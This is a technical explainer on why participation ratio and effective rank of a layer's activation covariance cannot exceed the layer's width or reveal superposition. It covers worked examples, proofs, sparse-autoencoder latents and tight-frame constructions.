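# Why participation ratio and effective rank cannot exceed layer width or reveal superposition

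## What do participation ratio, effective rank and superposition mean?

Participation ratio and effective rank are measures of dimensionality. Each is a single number that describes how many directions the variation in a dataset effectively spreads over. Researchers who study neural networks apply both to a layer's activity, recorded over many inputs. A value near 1 means that almost all the variation is along one direction, and a value near the number of neurons means that it is spread almost evenly over the whole space.

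A feature is a property of the input, such as the language of a text, that a layer represents as a direction. A layer in superposition represents more features than it has neurons, so the directions cannot all be orthogonal. Counting the dimensions a layer uses does not reveal how many features it represents, although both relate to how much the layer holds.

### Activations and their covariance

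A layer with $m$ neurons produces $m$ numbers for each input, its activations. Written in a fixed order, they form a vector $h$, a point in an $m$-dimensional space. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) calls this space the activation space, and its dimension $m$ is the layer's width. Neuroscientists represent the activity of biological neurons in the same way. For example, Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016), in *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity*, treat the firing rates of $N$ recorded neurons as points in $N$ dimensions.

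Running $T$ inputs through the network gives a cloud of $T$ points $h_1, \dots, h_T$ with mean $\bar h$. The covariance matrix of the cloud is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(h_t-\bar h)(h_t-\bar h)^{\top}.$$

The covariance matrix $C$ is an $m \times m$ table. Its diagonal holds the variance of each neuron, and the other entries show how much each pair of neurons varies together. It also gives the variance along any direction that mixes neurons, which is $u^{\top}Cu$ for a direction $u$ of length 1.

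If two neurons each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8, the variance is 1.8 along the diagonal direction in which both rise together. It is 0.2 along the perpendicular direction, in which one rises as the other falls. These two directions are the eigenvectors of $C$, and 1.8 and 0.2 are its eigenvalues. The covariance matrix of $m$ neurons has $m$ such perpendicular directions, along which the data vary without correlation. The covariance spectrum is the list of their variances, $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_m \ge 0$. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance of the neurons, which is the trace of $C$, the sum of its diagonal entries. If all the eigenvalues are equal, the data have the same variance in every direction and are isotropic.

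The oldest way to count dimensions is the rank of $C$, the number of eigenvalues above zero. Rank ignores how large those eigenvalues are, so the two neurons above have rank 2 even though nine tenths of their variance lies along one line. A little noise in every direction raises the rank of any layer to $m$. Participation ratio and effective rank give small eigenvalues less weight.

### The two formulas

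The participation ratio (PR) is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(C)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(C^2)}.$$

The trace formula can be computed without finding eigenvalues, because $\operatorname{tr}(C^2)$ is the sum of the squared entries of $C$. For the two neurons, it gives $2^2/(1+1+0.64+0.64) = 1.22$.

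Effective rank starts from each eigenvalue's share of the total variance, $p_i = \lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$. The shares are non-negative and sum to 1, so they have a Shannon entropy, the standard measure of how evenly a total is spread. Effective rank is the exponential of that entropy:

$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big),$$

where a share of zero contributes nothing. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) works out the value for eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2, which is 1.38, and for the more even pair 1.2 and 0.8, which is 1.96. Algebraic rank is 2 in both cases.

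For the four eigenvalues $(1,1,1,0)$, the sum and the sum of squares are both 3, so PR is $3^2/3 = 3$. Each nonzero eigenvalue is one third of the sum, so the entropy of these shares is $\ln 3$ and effective rank is $e^{\ln 3} = 3$. The rank is also 3.

For eigenvalues $(10,1,1,1)$, the three measures differ. Rank is 4, because no eigenvalue is zero. The sum is 13 and the sum of squares is 103, so PR is $169/103 = 1.64$. The largest eigenvalue has a share of $10/13$ and the other three have $1/13$ each, so the entropy is 0.794 and effective rank is $e^{0.794} = 2.21$.

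PR and effective rank differ more when a spectrum has a long tail. Suppose one eigenvalue is 100 and a hundred others are 1, so the large one holds half of the variance. PR is then $40{,}000/10{,}100$, or just under 4, while effective rank is exactly 20. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) explains that entropy is more sensitive to the tail than a ratio of second moments is. The paper applies both measures to text embeddings and finds that they often agree qualitatively.

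| Spectrum | Rank | Effective rank | PR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2.21 | 1.64 |
| 100, then one hundred 1s | 101 | 20 | 3.96 |

### One family of counts

Ecologists met the same problem when they counted species. A wood with ten oaks and one each of three other trees has four species, but a visitor sees mostly oak. Their answer was an "effective number of species", the number of equally common species that would be as diverse as the real community. Ricotta and Feoli (2024), in *Hill numbers everywhere. Does it make ecological sense?*, give the general formula, which goes back to work by Hill in 1973:

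$$N_q = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the relative abundance of species $i$, and the order $q$ sets how much weight common species get. If a layer's eigenvalue shares replace the abundances, the formula gives all three measures. At order 0, every nonzero share contributes 1 to the sum, so $N_0$ is the rank. At order 2, the formula becomes $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, which is PR. The formula is undefined at order 1 because it would divide by zero, but as $q$ approaches 1 it approaches the exponential of the Shannon entropy, which is effective rank.

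For the same shares, rank is at least as large as effective rank, which is at least as large as PR. Each is the reciprocal of a mean of the shares, with each share weighted by itself. PR uses the arithmetic mean, $\sum_i p_i \cdot p_i$, and effective rank uses the geometric mean, $\exp(\sum_i p_i \ln p_i)$. Rank uses the harmonic mean, which is 1 divided by the number of nonzero shares. The harmonic mean never exceeds the geometric mean, which never exceeds the arithmetic mean, and taking reciprocals reverses the order. For $(10,1,1,1)$ the harmonic, geometric and arithmetic means are 0.25, 0.45 and 0.61, and their reciprocals are the 4, 2.21 and 1.64 in the table. The three measures are equal only when all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal.

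*Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) uses Jensen's inequality to derive the part of this ordering that concerns PR and effective rank, and judges that the two characterise dimensionality similarly. *BenchScope* (2026), however, uses PR to estimate how many independent signals a set of AI benchmarks provides, because PR is the lower figure and so less likely to overstate that number. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial for psychologists, recommends the entropy version for general use and PR for a more conservative estimate.

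Hill numbers also behave like counts when two collections merge. If two groups of neurons vary independently of each other and have the same spectrum, every eigenvalue appears twice in the combined group. The square of the eigenvalues' sum quadruples and the sum of their squares doubles, so PR doubles. Rank and effective rank also double. This makes the numbers easy to read as quantities of something. Ricotta and Feoli warn ecologists against relying on that convenience, because reducing a whole distribution of abundances to one number always loses information.

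### Two conventions that change the answer

The name "effective rank" comes from signal processing. In *The Effective Rank* (2007), Roy and Vetterli wanted a version of rank that varies continuously, because standard numerical methods cannot minimise a whole number. They based their definition on the entropy of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches space along its principal directions. A covariance matrix's singular values are its eigenvalues, so for covariance matrices their definition is the same as the one above. In one of their examples, a $4 \times 4$ covariance matrix with correlation parameter $\rho$ has rank 4 whenever $|\rho| < 1$, but its effective rank is 3.08 at $\rho = 0.5$ and 1.49 at $\rho = 0.9$.

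The difference appears when the 2007 definition is applied to the matrix of activations, with one row per input and the mean removed. The singular values of that matrix are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues, and taking square roots makes a spectrum more even. For $(10,1,1,1)$ the roots are 3.16, 1, 1 and 1, and effective rank rises from 2.21 to 3.41 for the same data. Mixing the conventions can even reverse the ordering of the family. The order-2 formula gives 2.92 on the square roots, while the order-1 formula gives only 2.21 on the eigenvalues.

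Terminology also varies between papers, and some use "effective rank" for PR. Balduzzi (2026), in *Differential Functionalism*, defines the effective rank of a matrix as the square of the sum of its squared singular values, divided by the sum of their fourth powers, which is the PR formula. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) computes PR for a network's hidden activations and describes the same formula, applied to the weight matrices, as a measure of "effective rank". *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (2024) applies the entropy formula to eigenvalues, citing Hill, and calls the result effective dimension. A published value is therefore hard to interpret without the formula and the numbers that went into it.

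### From vibrating glass to recorded neurons

PR came out of solid-state physics. Balduzzi and *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* credit it to R. J. Bell and P. Dean, whose 1970 paper *Atomic vibrations in vitreous silica* computed how the atoms of a glass vibrate. In a perfect crystal, a vibration extends through the solid like a plane wave. Bell and Dean found that vibrations in glass are generally less extended, and most localised at high frequencies and near the edges of the frequency bands. Here $p_i$ is the share of one vibration that atom $i$ carries, and $1/\sum_i p_i^2$ is roughly the number of atoms that participate. The reciprocal, $\sum_i p_i^2$, became the standard test for Anderson localisation, in which disorder in a material confines a wave to a few sites.

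Neuroscientists apply the same formula to principal directions instead of atoms. *Interactions between Intrinsic and Stimulus-Evoked Activity in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2009) uses it to measure the "effective number of principal components" in the activity of simulated networks of 1,000 and 2,000 neurons. Mazzucato and colleagues applied it to groups of neurons in the taste cortex of rats and found that dimensionality grew with group size, and grew faster between trials than while the rats were tasting something. *Statistics of correlations in nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (Mato, Rigatuso and Torroba, 2025) describes the participation ratio as one of the most common tools for quantifying the dimension of neural activity.

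Most users read the result as a softened rank. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it this way, noting that PR is $n$ when there are $n$ equal eigenvalues and falls gradually towards $n-1$ as one of them shrinks. Del Giudice defines effective dimensionality as the number of orthogonal dimensions, all of equal variance, that would be equivalent to the covariation in the data. The data can vary in more directions than this number. One of his examples is an ellipsoid that varies in three directions but has an effective dimensionality of exactly 2 by the entropy measure. These measures also don't give the number of coordinates needed to locate a point. Points spread evenly around a circle need only one coordinate, the angle, but their PR is 2 because their covariance is isotropic in the plane.

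Correlations that look negligible pair by pair can also pull PR far down. Mazzucato and colleagues show that if $N$ neurons have equal variance and every pair has the same correlation $\rho$, then

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho^2}.$$

With 1,000 neurons and a correlation of 0.1, this comes to 91, and adding more neurons never raises it above 100. They also point out that the measure depends only on the covariance of the firing rates, not on other features of their distribution.

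### Features, superposition and interference

Work on superposition usually starts from a linear model. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, trace it to toy models that Elhage and colleagues published in 2022. In the notation used here there are $n$ features with values $f_1,\dots,f_n$, and the activation vector is

$$h = Wf = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\, w_i.$$

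$W$ is an $m \times n$ matrix whose columns $w_i$ are the feature directions. Each feature adds its direction to the activation, scaled by the feature's current value. In a toy model, the researcher sets $n$ and can inspect $W$ after training. For a real network, the equation is a hypothesis and the features are unknown.

The features in these models are usually sparse, meaning each is zero on most inputs. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* describes the regime of interest as one where far fewer features are active at once than there are neurons, and there are far fewer neurons than features.

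A space of $m$ dimensions has room for at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, so if $n$ exceeds $m$ some of the $w_i$ must overlap. The cost of overlap shows when one tries to read a feature back. Suppose all directions have length 1, and estimate feature $i$ by projecting the activation onto its direction:

$$w_i^{\top}h = f_i + \sum_{j\ne i}(w_i^{\top}w_j)\,f_j.$$

The sum on the right is interference, the contribution of other features whose directions overlap $w_i$.

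Shi and colleagues illustrate this with three non-negative features in two dimensions, their directions 120° apart, so that every overlap is $-\tfrac12$. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the three readings are $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. A ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, then recovers all three values exactly. If two features are active with value 1, each reads as $\tfrac12$. If all three are active with value 1, the directions cancel, the activation is zero, and no decoder can distinguish that input from an empty one. These failures are rare when features are sparse. If each feature is active independently on 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one.

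Shi and colleagues define features as being in superposition when their directions overlap and a single decoder can read back every feature in the set to a stated accuracy. They require the second condition because any number of directions can overlap in a plane, even if the features can't be recovered. They call the number of features that meet both conditions, divided by the width, the packing degree. Superposition in the usual sense means having more recoverable features than dimensions, which is a packing degree above 1.

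The number of features that can be recovered from a layer depends on the decoder. In their smallest example, one neuron stores two on-off features as $h = f_1 - f_2$. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the other, a ReLU decoder accounts for about 95% of the variance of each, and more as the features become rarer. The best linear decoder never accounts for more than 50%, so it recovers neither feature at any demanding standard of accuracy.

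Researchers often find polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated features. Superposition is one explanation for them, but a simple rotation can also produce them. If two features each have their own neuron and their directions are rotated by 45°, both neurons respond to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, and rotating back restores the original arrangement. This isn't superposition, because there are only two features in two dimensions. PR and effective rank stay the same under such a rotation, because it changes the eigenvectors but not the eigenvalues.

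### Looking for the features of a trained network

The main tool for estimating unknown features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small model trained on the activations of a layer. An encoder turns each activation vector $h$ into $K$ non-negative numbers, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds $h$ by adding up the corresponding directions from a learned dictionary, scaled by those numbers. Training typically rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many entries at once. Each dictionary entry together with its activation is called a latent, and researchers hope that latents correspond to features of the network. They usually set $K$ well above $m$, so counts based on latents can exceed the width. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) computes one such count as the exponential of an entropy over latent activity, then divides it by the number of neurons.

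Computing a covariance matrix is easier than training an SAE, which is one reason to hope that the covariance spectrum reveals the number of features. The PR formula can count features when they are already known. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) applies it to the lengths of the $n$ feature directions in a toy model, where the result ranges from 1 to $n$ and exceeds $m$ as soon as superposition begins. Researchers don't have a list of feature directions for a trained network, so they usually apply the formula to the eigenvalues of the activation covariance.

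In the simplest case, PR and effective rank both equal the number of features. Let $n$ uncorrelated features, with $n \le m$, have equal variance $\sigma^2$ and perpendicular directions of length 1. Then $C = \sigma^2\sum_i w_i w_i^{\top}$ has $n$ eigenvalues equal to $\sigma^2$ and $m-n$ zeros, so both measures equal $n$. They fall below $n$ when the variances are unequal: four perpendicular features with variances 10, 1, 1 and 1 have a PR of 1.64. One could still read the measures as approximate feature counts. A layer of 512 neurons with a PR of 40 would then hold about forty features and have enough dimensions to represent them without superposition. The inference to be tested is that such a dimension count can show how many features a layer holds, even when the features may outnumber the neurons.

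## Why can neither measure exceed the number of neurons?

A layer of 512 neurons has a participation ratio and an effective rank of at most 512, whether it represents ten features or ten thousand. Neither measure can exceed the number of nonzero eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, and that number is at most the number of neurons. This argument requires no assumption about features, so the limit is the same for every layer of a given width.

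### At most one nonzero eigenvalue per neuron

The covariance matrix $C$ is $m \times m$, so it has $m$ eigenvalues, and its rank $r$ is at most $m$. A small sample lowers the limit further. The data vary only in directions that the $T$ centred vectors $h_t - \bar h$ span. These vectors add up to zero, so each is minus the sum of the others, and together they span at most $T-1$ dimensions. Therefore

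$$r \le \min(m,\; T-1).$$

Three inputs, for example, give three points, which always lie in a plane. If a researcher runs 200 inputs through a layer of 4,096 neurons, the measured PR cannot exceed 199, and it is usually lower than the true value even when it is well below that limit.

Some researchers take the eigenvalues from a different matrix. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* defines PR with a matrix that has one row and one column per input. With 100,000 inputs this matrix has 100,000 eigenvalues, which seems to leave room for a PR far above the width. Let $X$ be the $m \times T$ matrix whose columns are the centred activation vectors, so that $C = XX^{\top}/T$. The matrix that compares inputs is proportional to $X^{\top}X$. If $XX^{\top}u = \lambda u$ with $\lambda \neq 0$, then

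$$X^{\top}X\,(X^{\top}u) = X^{\top}(XX^{\top}u) = \lambda\,(X^{\top}u),$$

so $\lambda$ is also an eigenvalue of $X^{\top}X$. The same step works in reverse. The two matrices therefore have the same nonzero eigenvalues, and all the others in the larger matrix are zero.

The limit is the number of neurons in the covariance matrix, which may be only some of those under study. Neuroscientists often record a few hundred cells from a region that contains millions. The corrected estimator in the same paper estimates the PR of the whole population, so its result can exceed the number of recorded cells. In an artificial network, a researcher can record every neuron in the layer, and the limit is then the layer's width.

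### From eigenvalues to the two measures

The ordering of the Hill numbers already implies that PR and effective rank are at most the rank, and each limit also has a short direct proof. For PR, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $(\sum a_i b_i)^2 \le \sum a_i^2 \sum b_i^2$, applies to the $r$ nonzero eigenvalues and a list of $r$ ones:

$$\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{r}\lambda_i\cdot 1\Big)^2 \le r\sum_{i=1}^{r}\lambda_i^2.$$

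Dividing both sides by $\sum\lambda_i^2$ gives $\mathrm{PR} \le r$. The two sides are equal only if the lists are proportional, which means all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal. Balduzzi gives the same bound and condition for equality.

The size of the shortfall depends on how uneven the eigenvalues are. If the nonzero eigenvalues have mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, their sum is $r\mu$ and the sum of their squares is $r(\mu^2+v)$, so

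$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{r}{1+v/\mu^2}.$$

For $(10,1,1,1)$ the mean is 3.25 and the variance is 15.19, which gives $4/2.44 = 1.64$, as before.

Effective rank is at most $r$ because entropy is largest when all shares are equal. The logarithm is a concave function, so an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average. Weighting each nonzero share by itself gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{r} p_i\ln\frac{1}{p_i} \;\le\; \ln\sum_{i=1}^{r} p_i\cdot\frac{1}{p_i} \;=\; \ln r.$$

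Taking exponentials gives $\mathrm{erank} \le r$, with equality only when every nonzero share is $1/r$. Roy and Vetterli prove this for the singular values of any $M \times N$ matrix, whose rank is at most the smaller of $M$ and $N$. The limit is the same for eigenvalues and singular values because taking square roots doesn't change how many values are nonzero.

Either measure equals $m$ only if all $m$ eigenvalues are equal, so that the layer's activations are isotropic. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) describes an experiment in which eight underlying variables generate the data, and an encoder with $M$ outputs is trained with a penalty that favours isotropic outputs. With fewer than eight outputs, PR was exactly $M$. Linear regression on those outputs recovered only about $M/8$ of the variance of the underlying variables. The encoder had copied an $M$-dimensional part of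 them and discarded the rest, so it wasn't using superposition. With more than eight outputs, and up to sixteen, PR stayed at eight. PR therefore matched the encoder's width when there were fewer than eight outputs, and didn't indicate how many variables had generated the data.

The Cauchy–Schwarz step also sets a minimum on how much feature directions overlap. Suppose $n$ directions of length 1 lie in $m$ dimensions, with $n > m$. Their matrix of inner products, $W^{\top}W$, has trace $n$ and at most $m$ nonzero eigenvalues, so its squared entries add up to at least $n^2/m$. The diagonal entries contribute $n$ to this sum. Shi and colleagues derive from this that the squared overlaps between different directions add up to at least $n(n-m)/m$, counting each pair twice. For five directions in a plane, this total is at least 7.5.

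### Linear maps into a larger space

One might try to escape the limit by mapping the activations into a larger space before computing the covariance. A linear map doesn't help. Let $z = Ah + b$, where $A$ is a $K \times m$ matrix and $K$ is much larger than $m$. The constant $b$ shifts every point equally and drops out of the covariance, which is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(z) = A\,C\,A^{\top}.$$

This matrix is $K \times K$, but the rank of a product never exceeds the rank of any factor, so its rank is at most $m$. Geometrically, the map puts all the data on a flat $m$-dimensional sheet inside the larger space.

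In the tutorial *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*, Wu and Pillow (2025) illustrate this with three input neurons that drive four output neurons. The weights define four directions in the input space, one for each output, but communication has only three dimensions even at full rank. Their model also adds independent noise to each output, so the covariance of the four outputs has rank 4, but the extra dimension contains nothing from the inputs.

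A linear map can still raise a PR that is below the limit. The pair of neurons with eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2 has a PR of 1.22. Dividing each principal coordinate by its standard deviation makes both eigenvalues 1 and raises PR to 2, the highest value any linear map of those two neurons can give.

The same argument limits PR to the number of features. In the linear model, $h = Wf$ is a linear function of the $n$ feature values, so the rank of $C$ is at most $n$ as well as at most $m$. If noise is negligible, a layer with a PR of 40 must have at least 40 features, even if they are correlated or differ in variance. The argument gives no upper limit on $n$, so a PR of 40 doesn't imply that the layer has only about 40 features.

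### Do the latents of a sparse autoencoder escape the limit?

An SAE maps $m$ activations to $K$ latents, so the latents have a $K \times K$ covariance matrix. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* describes an attempt to correct for feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one feature of the network among several latents and so inflates the count. The researchers expected latents that always occur together to be spurious splits, and they looked for them in the eigenvalues of the latents' $K \times K$ co-occurrence matrix.

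They gave up on the approach because, in their account, covariance matrices have rank at most the number of neurons, which makes superposition beyond that number impossible to detect. In appendix A.6, they argue that the same limit applies to SAEs, since expanding from $m$ neurons to a larger dictionary yields a covariance of rank at most $m$, whatever the dictionary's size. The paper's entropy-based feature count avoids the problem because it doesn't involve eigenvalues.

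The claim is correct for an SAE's pre-activations, $W_{\text{enc}}h+b$, which are a linear image of the layer, and for the reconstruction, which is a vector of $m$ numbers. It does not hold in general for the latents. The SAEs in the paper compute $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b)$, and ReLU isn't linear, so the formula $ACA^{\top}$ doesn't apply.

We can show this with the one-neuron code from the previous section. Two independent features each equal 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and a single neuron stores them as $h = f_1 - f_2$. The neuron has value 1 with probability $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$ and value $-1$ with the same probability. It is 0 on the remaining 82% of inputs, so its variance is 0.18.

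Now give this layer an SAE with two latents, $z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. Each is 1 on 9% of inputs and 0 otherwise, and they are never active together. Each latent therefore has variance $0.09 - 0.09^2 = 0.0819$. Their covariance is $0 - 0.09^2 = -0.0081$. This gives

$$\operatorname{Cov}(z)=\begin{pmatrix}0.0819 & -0.0081\\ -0.0081 & 0.0819\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $0.0819+0.0081 = 0.09$ and $0.0819-0.0081 = 0.0738$. Neither is zero, so the rank is 2 although the layer has one neuron. PR is $0.1638^2/(0.09^2+0.0738^2) = 1.98$.

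| Quantity | Eigenvalues | Rank | Effective rank | PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron, $h$ | 0.18 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pre-activations, $(h,-h)$ | 0.36, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Latents, $(z_1,z_2)$ | 0.09, 0.0738 | 2 | 1.99 | 1.98 |
| Reconstruction, $z_1-z_2$ | 0.18 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The extra dimension comes from the ReLU, which bends the line that contains the data. The neuron's three values, $-1$, 0 and 1, lie on a line, and so do the three pairs of pre-activations. After the ReLU, the pairs are $(0,1)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$, which do not lie on a line.

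The latents' PR can exceed the layer's width by any amount. For example, a layer of two neurons can represent 100 features as directions evenly spaced around a circle, with exactly one feature, chosen at random, active on each input. The layer's activations are isotropic in the plane, so its PR is 2. Each direction can have a latent with a threshold just high enough that neighbouring features don't activate it, because a direction's inner product with itself is 1 and its inner product with its neighbours is slightly smaller. Exactly one latent is then active on each input. The sum of the 100 latents is constant, so their covariance has one zero eigenvalue. The other 99 eigenvalues are equal, so the latents' PR is 99.

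A ReLU can also raise the rank when the latents represent only one quantity. Suppose a single neuron's activation $h$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $K$ latents respond above evenly spaced thresholds, $z_k = \mathrm{ReLU}(h - k/K)$ for $k = 0,\dots,K-1$. Each latent bends at a different point, so no weighted sum of them is constant, and their covariance has rank $K$. But the latents rise together, so most of their variance lies along one direction, and PR approaches only about 1.09 as $K$ grows. High rank in the latents is therefore not evidence by itself that the layer holds many features.

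In *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025) study the same effect in models of the brain where a few hidden variables drive many neurons through a nonlinearity. They find that low-dimensional computations can generate high-dimensional activity. They also note that some earlier models confine activity to flat low-dimensional surfaces, which conflicts with recent recordings.

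*Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that ReLUs in trained convolutional networks raised the dimensionality of their inputs by a factor of only $1.16 \pm 0.19$, while the weight matrices before them did most of the compressing. These ReLUs act on each neuron separately and leave the number of neurons unchanged, so the layer's output has the same limit as its input. The dimensionality of an SAE's latents can exceed the layer's width because there are more latents than neurons, but it cannot exceed the number of latents, $K$, or $T-1$, whichever is smaller.

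The eigenvalues of an SAE's latents can therefore carry information that the layer's own spectrum lacks. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses them to compare encoders with dictionaries 25 times the layer's width. It computes the effective rank of $Z^{\top}Z$, where $Z$ has one row per input and one column per latent, to measure how varied the combinations of active latents are. As more latents were allowed to be active on each input, effective rank levelled off for standard SAEs but kept growing for an encoder that picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. This comparison doesn't test whether effective rank exceeds the layer's width.

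The abandoned attempt to detect split features could also have worked in some cases. If two latents always have proportional activations, one of them adds only a zero eigenvalue to the covariance. Adding a copy of $z_1$ to the one-neuron example gives three latents, but the covariance still has rank 2, so the duplicate is detectable from the spectrum. A split in which each latent covers different inputs would not be detectable this way, because those latents vary separately.

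### Local intrinsic dimension

Covariance describes the whole cloud of points, while local intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point among its close neighbours. TwoNN, a common estimator, uses the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. Local dimension also cannot exceed $m$, since the points lie in an $m$-dimensional space. For sparse features it is usually much smaller, because it follows the number of features active at once. *From Flat to Hierarchical* describes the usual model, in which each activation vector combines at most $k$ directions from a much larger dictionary. If the active features vary continuously and their directions are linearly independent, the points near a typical input fill a flat region with one dimension per active feature. A layer of 512 neurons with 20 features active on each input then has local dimension 20, whether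 the dictionary holds 10,000 features or 100,000.

That value is difficult to measure. There are more than $10^{61}$ ways to choose 20 features from 10,000, so if the choices are close to random, a point's nearest neighbours in a sample almost never have the same active set. The estimate then reflects distances between points on different pieces. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* also reports that TwoNN and similar methods are often highly sensitive to noise. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* finds that its feature count for the small language model Pythia-70M peaks in the early-to-middle layers, as intrinsic dimension did in earlier work by Ansuini and colleagues. Feature count and intrinsic dimension can follow a similar pattern across layers and still differ greatly in size, since only the feature count can exceed the width.

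## What covariance do many overlapping sparse features produce?

A layer with thousands of overlapping sparse features can have the same covariance matrix as a layer with one feature per neuron. The covariance depends on each feature's variance and direction. If the variances are similar and the directions are well spread, the layer is close to isotropic, and PR and effective rank are close to the width. If a few features account for most of the variance, PR can be far below the width even in heavy superposition.

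### From feature values to covariance

In the linear model $h = Wf$, the covariance of the activations is $C = W\operatorname{Cov}(f)\,W^{\top}$. If the features are uncorrelated and feature $i$ has variance $v_i$, then $\operatorname{Cov}(f)$ is diagonal and

$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\, w_i w_i^{\top}.$$

Each feature adds variance along its own direction and none perpendicular to it. The covariance formula is the same whether or not the directions overlap.

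Sparsity affects this sum only through $v_i$. In the toy model of *Emergent phases of superposition*, for example, a feature is nonzero with probability $p$, and its nonzero values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. Its variance is $\tfrac43 p - p^2$, which is 0.0132 for $p = 0.01$. A Gaussian feature with the same variance is nonzero on every input, but it adds the same term to $C$. Replacing every sparse feature in the layer with a Gaussian one of equal variance therefore leaves PR, effective rank and every eigenvalue unchanged.

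Sparsity matters a great deal to whether a network benefits from superposition in the first place, because sparse features are rarely active together. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, make this precise for a small network that must compute a weighted sum of squared features with fewer neurons than features. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

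$$(k-1)\sum_i\big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2-b_i\big)^2 + 2\sum_{i\ne j}(w_i^{\top}w_j)^2,$$

where $b_i$ is the importance of feature $i$ and $k$ is the average fourth power of a feature's value. The first term is the cost of representing features too weakly or too strongly, and the second is the cost of overlap. A large $k$ makes overlap relatively cheap. Sharing dimensions lowers the loss only if $k$ exceeds 3, its value for a Gaussian. A feature that is nonzero with probability $p$, and spread evenly over a symmetric range when it is, has $k = 9/(5p)$, so sharing can pay when $p$ is below 0.6.

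The covariance contains only second moments, so it doesn't determine $k$, which is a fourth moment. In this model, sparse features favor sharing dimensions and Gaussian features don't, but both produce the same covariance for the same directions.

### Five features in a plane

Suppose a layer has two neurons and five uncorrelated features of equal variance $v$. Their directions have length 1 and point to the corners of a regular pentagon, at angles $\theta_i = 0°, 72°, 144°, 216°$ and $288°$. The sum in the formula for $C$ is

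$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_iw_i^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}\sum\cos^2\theta_i & \sum\cos\theta_i\sin\theta_i\\ \sum\cos\theta_i\sin\theta_i & \sum\sin^2\theta_i\end{pmatrix}.$$

Since $\cos^2\theta = \tfrac12(1+\cos 2\theta)$, the first entry is $\tfrac52 + \tfrac12\sum\cos 2\theta_i$. The doubled angles are also 72° apart, so their cosines add up to zero and the entry is 2.5. The other diagonal entry is 2.5 for the same reason, and the off-diagonal entries, which are half the sum of the doubled angles' sines, are zero. Therefore

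$$C = 2.5\,v\,I.$$

Both eigenvalues are $2.5v$, so PR and effective rank are both 2. Two perpendicular features of variance $2.5v$, one per neuron, produce the same covariance matrix.

The pentagon is an example of a tight frame, a set of more directions than dimensions for which $\sum_i w_iw_i^{\top} = A\,I$ for some number $A$. If $n$ directions of length 1 form a tight frame in $m$ dimensions, taking the trace of both sides gives $A = n/m$. Shi and colleagues note that exactly these arrangements reach the minimum total squared overlap given in the previous section. These arrangements also make the covariance isotropic when the features have equal variance.

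Tight frames are easy to build at any size. For example, one can combine 100 sets of 512 mutually perpendicular directions, with each set rotated at random relative to the others. If the features are uncorrelated and each has variance $v$, each set contributes $vI$ to the covariance, so the 51,200 features give $C = 100vI$. A layer with 512 uncorrelated features of variance $100v$, one per neuron, has the same covariance, so PR and effective rank are exactly 512 for both layers.

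The active features in such a layer can still be identified. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* studies on-off features that are independently active with equal probability. Its decoder projects the activation onto each feature's direction, subtracts a threshold and applies a ReLU. If the directions nearly form a tight frame and no two overlap much, the decoder correctly identifies all the active features with high probability. This holds for an expected number of active features up to order $m/\log n$, where $m$ is the number of neurons and $n$ is the number of features. For 512 neurons and 51,200 features, $m/\ln n$ is about 47, but the order notation omits a constant factor that could make the actual limit lower.

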